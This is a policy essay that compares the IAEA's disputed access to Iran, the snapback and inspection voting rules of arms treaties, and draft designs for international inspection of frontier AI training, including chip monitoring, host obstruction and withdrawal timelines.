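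The IAEA does not know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which would be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. It can no longer conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons. This is not evidence that Iran is building a weapon, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

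Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out IAEA access to the bombed nuclear sites on 15 November until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he also suspected the IAEA of wanting to find out how well American weapons had worked. There is no public evidence that the inspectors are helping anyone choose targets, but UNSCOM's history makes the fear hard to dismiss. If the IAEA reports where the uranium is, its member states will learn the location, and two of them have already bombed the sites.

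In a note published in Mehr News Agency's *ايران* (2026), Iran also argues that its safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. This is a reasonable excuse for keeping inspectors out of a site while bombs are falling nearby, but a much weaker explanation for 16 months without a full account of the material. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA has acknowledged the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has proposed a gradual return to inspections, starting with small technical steps.

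At an IAEA Board meeting on 19 November, Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that they were blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state television channel Press TV. Both sides have a point, but only Iran can give inspectors access to the sites.

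### The snapback rule

The 2015 deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran, and its Western members worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, solved this with a rule known as snapback:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.
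3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return automatically.

The Security Council votes on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief, so a single veto from Britain, France or the United States would bring the sanctions back, and Russia could not use its veto to stop this. Germany could also start the process, although it has no permanent seat.

The United States tried to use the rule in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant, but 13 of the other 14 Council members disagreed and the attempt failed. Drafters of a similar rule need to specify whether a state can still use it after leaving the agreement.

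Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they used snapback on 28 August 2025. They were running out of time, because the rule would expire on 18 October. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

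Both proposals fell five votes short of the nine they needed, so no veto was required to block them. The rule protected the three European governments from a Russian veto, as its drafters had intended, but Russia, China and Iran regard the restored sanctions as invalid. The sanctions therefore have effect mainly where other governments apply them.

### Restoring sanctions without restoring access

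Snapback restored the old resolutions, including a demand that Iran give the IAEA the access it requests. Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to admit inspectors, so the extra obligation changed little in practice. Other governments can freeze Iranian money in their own banks without Iran's cooperation, but they need that cooperation to inspect a tunnel in Isfahan.

Using the rule also meant that the European governments could no longer use it as a threat. In September 2025 they could offer to hold back the sanctions in return for inspections. Once the sanctions were in force, they could only offer to lift them, and Russia and China had no reason to help enforce or lift them. Iran blames the European governments' confrontational approach for the collapse of the Cairo agreement. That explanation is self-serving, since Iran chose to end the agreement, but the sanctions did not bring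 the inspectors back.

The European governments still had a difficult choice. If they had let the snapback rule expire in October, they would have lost the threat of restoring sanctions anyway, and Iran would have faced no penalty for keeping the IAEA out. A rule with no end date would have let them wait longer for Iran's answer. It might also have let them restore sanctions in stages, starting with arms and leaving trade for later, so that they could still threaten Iran with the rest.

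The IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council again in September 2026, where a permanent member can block any new measure. An interim deal between the United States and Iran was a more direct attempt to secure access. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*, Grossi said the deal required access for his inspectors, while Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal. In November, fighting was still going on and there was no final deal.

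### Two ways to vote on an inspection

Voting rules can also determine whether an inspection happens at all. Two arms treaties let a member request an inspection of another member it suspects of cheating, but they have opposite defaults on whether the inspection goes ahead.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members (31 of 41) vote to stop it within 12 hours. They can do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state can take part in the decision. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, an inspection would start only if at least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members voted for it.

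Suppose a council of 51 members, which includes neither the accuser nor the accused, had to decide on the same request under each rule. Twenty-four members want the inspection, 20 oppose it and seven abstain.

| Rule | Motion | Votes needed | Votes for the motion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Start the inspection | 30 | 24 | No inspection |
| Chemical weapons | Stop the inspection | 39 | 20 | Inspection goes ahead |

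The test-ban rule prevents the inspection even though more members support it than oppose it. Supporters would have to win over six of the seven abstainers for it to go ahead. To block it under the chemical weapons rule, opponents would have to win over all seven abstainers and 12 of the supporters. The difference matters most for governments that would rather not offend either side, because abstaining works against an inspection under the test-ban rule but in its favor under the chemical weapons rule.

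The test-ban rule protects states from inspections used as cover for spying, which Iraq's experience shows can happen. To guard against the same danger, the chemical weapons treaty limits how long an inspection can last, lets the inspected state shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, and allows the Council to consider making the accuser cover the costs of an abusive request. These protections seem better because they restrict what inspectors can see without letting the accused state's allies block the inspection.

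A favourable voting rule helps only if a state requests an inspection. No state requested a challenge inspection in the chemical weapons treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because accusers feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. An accused state could also turn the inspectors away at the airport. That would break the treaty, but Iraq shut out UNSCOM despite being legally obliged to admit it.

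The test-ban treaty reverses the default once an inspection is under way. The inspectors would send the Executive Council a progress report within 25 days and continue unless at least 26 members, a majority of the full council, voted to stop them. If six of the abstainers in the example had voted to start the inspection, the 20 opponents would have needed six more votes to end it.

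## Proposals for international inspection of AI development

As of December 2026, no worldwide body may inspect an AI developer, though the European Union can demand access to models that companies sell there. No treaty gives anyone rights over AI like those the IAEA has over Iran's nuclear sites, even though those rights are contested. Several governments now want a worldwide inspection body, and researchers have worked out in some detail how it could operate.

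### What governments have agreed so far

Inspections would mean little without the United States and China. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement. They did agree to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

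That channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But each side would share only what it chose to disclose. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also pointed out that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said they promised more cooperation on AI. However, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough and mentions no offer by either side to admit inspectors. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

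Other governments have proposed going further. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders signed. It calls for independent evaluators to have enough access to assess risks, and asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Nearly 30 countries have supported it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

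Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the statement is not binding and creates no agency, and that neither the United States nor China signed it at the launch. Stubb would personally like a UN body similar to the IAEA. But he left its form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries later met online, and Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts will discuss possible international mechanisms.

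On 9 November nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It relies on national authorities and independent evaluators and does not provide for an international inspector. The developers promised to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so OpenAI could sign without improving its terms for Apollo or METR. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

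The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, has no power to inspect AI development. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and write a yearly report on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits. They can ask developers for information, but developers don't have to provide it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The United States could not block the panel in the Assembly, but it would probably object more strongly to inspectors.

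Matt O'Shaughnessy, a former State Department official, told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. That seems right, because an American company has no duty to admit a foreign inspector unless American law requires it to.

### The main designs

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-known studies, is about methods of checking. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for which it was written, says that it explores five families of possible agreements and that an ideal scheme would show one state that another was following the rules while both kept their most important secrets. According to IAPS, a research institute whose staff contributed to the report, its technical and political assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. The report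 compares possible agreements but does not draft a charter for an inspectorate.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks on anyone who uses thousands of advanced chips for months:

1. Security features inside the chips record traces of what they compute.
2. Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the host declared.
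3. Sensors measure things like electricity use to estimate how much computing a site has done, and separate trusted chips rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies gather their own evidence.

For example, if the sensors showed that all 10,000 chips at a site had been busy but the declared work needed only 8,000, the host would have to explain what the other 2,000 were doing.

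The paper's summary does not cover how a treaty would fund inspectors, how members would vote, or how the arrangement would be renewed or ended. The paper does discuss governments that refuse to cooperate. A treaty could make refusal itself a violation, and other states could presume that the government was hiding something worse.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest set of draft treaty clauses. It was written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at everything) could cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, well below what the most advanced models use, and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An earlier draft,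 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and noted that the UN Secretary-General supported an agency similar to the IAEA.

The table compares the institute's draft with the IAEA's own rules, which an AI agency modelled on it might copy.

| Clause | Scher and colleagues' draft | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | States choose to join, but outsiders lose access to AI chips and may face force | States choose to join, and each signs its own safeguards agreement |
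| Staff | The council appoints a director-general for four years, renewable once; the United States and China supply inspectors for training sites | The Board appoints a director general for four years, with approval from all members; inspectors are agency staff |
| Funding | Council members pay | All members pay |
| Access | Continuous at declared data centres, and within 24 hours at a suspected site | Mainly declared nuclear sites, and more under the Additional Protocol |
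| Voting | The United States and China must both agree | A majority of the 35-state Board decides most questions, and two-thirds the budget |
| Renewal | No expiry date, with a review every three years | No expiry date |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, and the state must give up or disable its large groups of chips | Three months' notice to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Refusal | Sanctions, and in the last resort sabotage or military strikes | The Board can report the state to the Security Council |

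The biggest weakness in Scher and colleagues' draft is the voting rule. A challenge inspection would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. This part of the draft is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it omits the rules that keep the accused state out of the decision and let the inspection go ahead by default. Perhaps neither power would sign without a veto, and the draft lets each run its own intelligence operations as a substitute. Still, challenge inspections under this rule would mostly be useful against other countries.

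The same rule affects the staff. Neither power alone could dismiss the director-general, but either could refuse a second term. Both governments must also agree on the budget, and the draft has no fallback if they can't agree.

The proposal handles permission to train much better, because a run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. A government that expelled the inspectors would therefore make any further large run illegal, without a vote.

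### What inspectors would need from the host

Nuclear inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and send the sample to a laboratory abroad, but AI inspectors would usually have to work with what the host provided. The model is a very large file and one of the host's most valuable secrets, and Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training site.

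The host could therefore obstruct an inspection without openly refusing it:

- Testing a model takes a lot of computing. The host could provide too few chips, and inspectors would depend on it as METR depended on OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation.
- The host controls the electricity and cooling, and could blame a power failure for an interrupted test.
- The host could supply a different model from the one it really uses. Inspectors would need training records to detect this.
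- Foreign inspectors need visas and often security clearances. The host could delay these for months, or reject the people who know its systems best, as Iran did with the IAEA.

Each of these problems can also happen innocently. Data centres lose power, and a government has good reason to vet foreigners before they see its most sensitive technology. Other states might argue for weeks about whether the host was really refusing inspection, and AI developers can train a new model in that time.

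### Ways to depend less on the host

Jointly built equipment would let inspectors rely less on the host's instruments. Both sides would examine the design of the sensors and data taps in advance, so neither could easily hide a backdoor in them. But in July 2025 Baker and colleagues reported that many of these technologies had not been built or properly tested, and that states could probably get around them until research improved.

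In a nuclear disarmament project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway jointly built a device for checking warheads without revealing their design, and tested it in exercises that used no real warheads. This shows that two governments can build such equipment together, though these two were allies.

The IAEA and the OPCW both use inspectors from several countries, so the idea is well tested. A mixed team can keep working if one government recalls its inspectors, and its findings are taken more seriously, as those of the UN panel on North Korea were. Mixing nationalities doesn't help if the host country excludes all inspectors. Scher and colleagues would also let the inspected state approve the members of a challenge inspection team, which gives that state another chance to delay.

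Monitoring from outside a site has an even longer record. Under a 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could station inspectors at the gates of certain factories in each other's territory for 13 years. The inspectors could weigh vehicles that came out and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. Similar inspectors at an AI site could miss a trained model, because it can leave through a cable and doesn't have to go by road or rail as a missile does.

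Outside monitoring is better at finding data centres than at showing what they do. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a site with about 10,000 H100s (advanced Nvidia AI chips). They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Heat, electricity use and network traffic can give clues about whether a site is training a new model or running an existing one, but this evidence may not persuade other governments.

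Evidence stored abroad would survive if the host later shut the inspectors out. The IAEA already collects encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors around the world. With AI, however, a detailed log might reveal how the host trains its models. The host could instead send abroad a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the log. Inspectors could then check that a log was unaltered, but only if the host showed it to them.

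Rival governments do not seem to have tried any of these remedies at an AI data centre. A small trial at one site on each side would reveal more about them than another year of studies.

### When one state suspends access

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois act. Each posts inspectors at the other's large data centres, and one of B's sites has 100,000 H100s. B then tells A's inspectors to leave, saying it has found a spy among them, and gives notice that it is withdrawing from the agreement.

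A knows within hours that it has lost access, and it still has any records it received before B cut the connection. Satellites can soon confirm that the site is still hot and therefore still running, but they can't show whether B is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. A might not find out until months later, when an employee talks or B releases the model.

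B needs much less time than that. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations under favourable conditions. The limit in this example is 10,000 times higher, and B has 6,250 times as many chips. If B is equally efficient, it can reach the limit in 7.3 × 10,000 ÷ 6,250 days, or about 12 days.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires a withdrawing party to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable large groups of chips.

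| Day | What B could have done | Under 90 days' notice | Under 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Reached the limit once | B is still bound | B is still bound |
| 90 | Enough computing to reach it seven times | B is free to train | B is still bound and should be disabling its chips |
| 365 | Enough computing to reach it 31 times | B has been free for nine months | B is free but should have no large groups of chips left |

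Under the short clause, A has three months to call B's conduct a breach and organise sanctions. After that it can only bargain. Under the long clause, A has a year, and a much stronger complaint if B keeps its chips. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, A could also sabotage or bomb the site as a last resort if it had credible evidence that B was working towards superintelligence. The two powers' council would review the attack only afterwards. This would be an extremely dangerous way for nuclear-armed rivals to settle a dispute over access.

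A long notice period can also hurt the state that complied. If A decided to leave as well, it would have to wait a year while B might already be training. If B suspended access without announcing its withdrawal, as Iran has done with the IAEA, neither notice period would begin. International law generally lets a state suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach by the other side, and the agreement should confirm that shutting out inspectors counts as one.

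Both clauses are too slow because B can finish a forbidden run in 12 days. A better rule would require chips to be switched off whenever inspectors can't check them. Scher and colleagues include a version of this, but they let either power veto the technical body's decisions, so B could veto the order to switch off its chips. The treaty could instead require B to switch off the site automatically after 48 hours without inspector access.

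B could ignore that rule too, but A would find out quickly. A site with 100,000 H100s uses more than 100 megawatts, so it is much easier to tell by satellite whether it is off than what it is computing. B might secretly keep 5,000 chips running, but those chips would take nearly eight months to reach the limit.

Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. AI computing usually continues by default when states disagree, but under these options it would end. They would also let one power shut down the other's chips over an unrelated quarrel. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both monitor and punish, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any punishment. But if the state facing punishment is one of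 those parties, it could again veto the action against it.

### Objections to admitting inspectors

Governments fear that inspectors will spy, as the United States did when it used UNSCOM to eavesdrop in Iraq. AI sites could be even more tempting targets, because a stolen model would be useful immediately. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. The approach is promising, but it will address the fear of spying only once rival governments trust the tools, many of which were still at the research stage in 2025.

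Scher and colleagues' draft would require the technical body to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both the United States and China, so the two powers could check each other's conclusions. This would increase the danger for some countries. A French company that declared its data centre, for example, would be informing two foreign governments with large intelligence services. The draft could limit this danger by having the body send them only the evidence of a possible violation.

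Companies have a similar objection about trade secrets. For a run above 10²² operations, the draft would let inspectors examine all the training code and data, though under supervision and with safeguards against copying. Chinese developers may also resist inspection. Chan told AFP that they are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Confidential reports would ease that fear, but the public would then have to trust the inspectors' governments to act on them.

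The burdens would also be unequal, with the United States and China giving up the most because they have the leading developers and would pay for the inspections. Trump told CBS in November that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States in "a deep second position". The usual reply, that China would face the same limits, is persuasive only if the inspections work, because a country that secretly broke the limits would gain a lead.

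States without leading developers could fairly complain that they had no say. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone, and a country that wanted to leave would have to surrender its large groups of chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal too, since it requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. Many of those states joined anyway, partly because they didn't want their neighbours to acquire nuclear weapons.

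Scher and colleagues offer smaller countries continued use of AI, regular review conferences, and possible later seats on the council. The limit on chips would also spare most organisations from inspection, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals owned that many. But a possible seat is a weak promise when the two existing members decide who gets one. Giving other countries some elected seats from the start, with votes but no vetoes, would make the agreement fairer while letting both existing members keep their vetoes.
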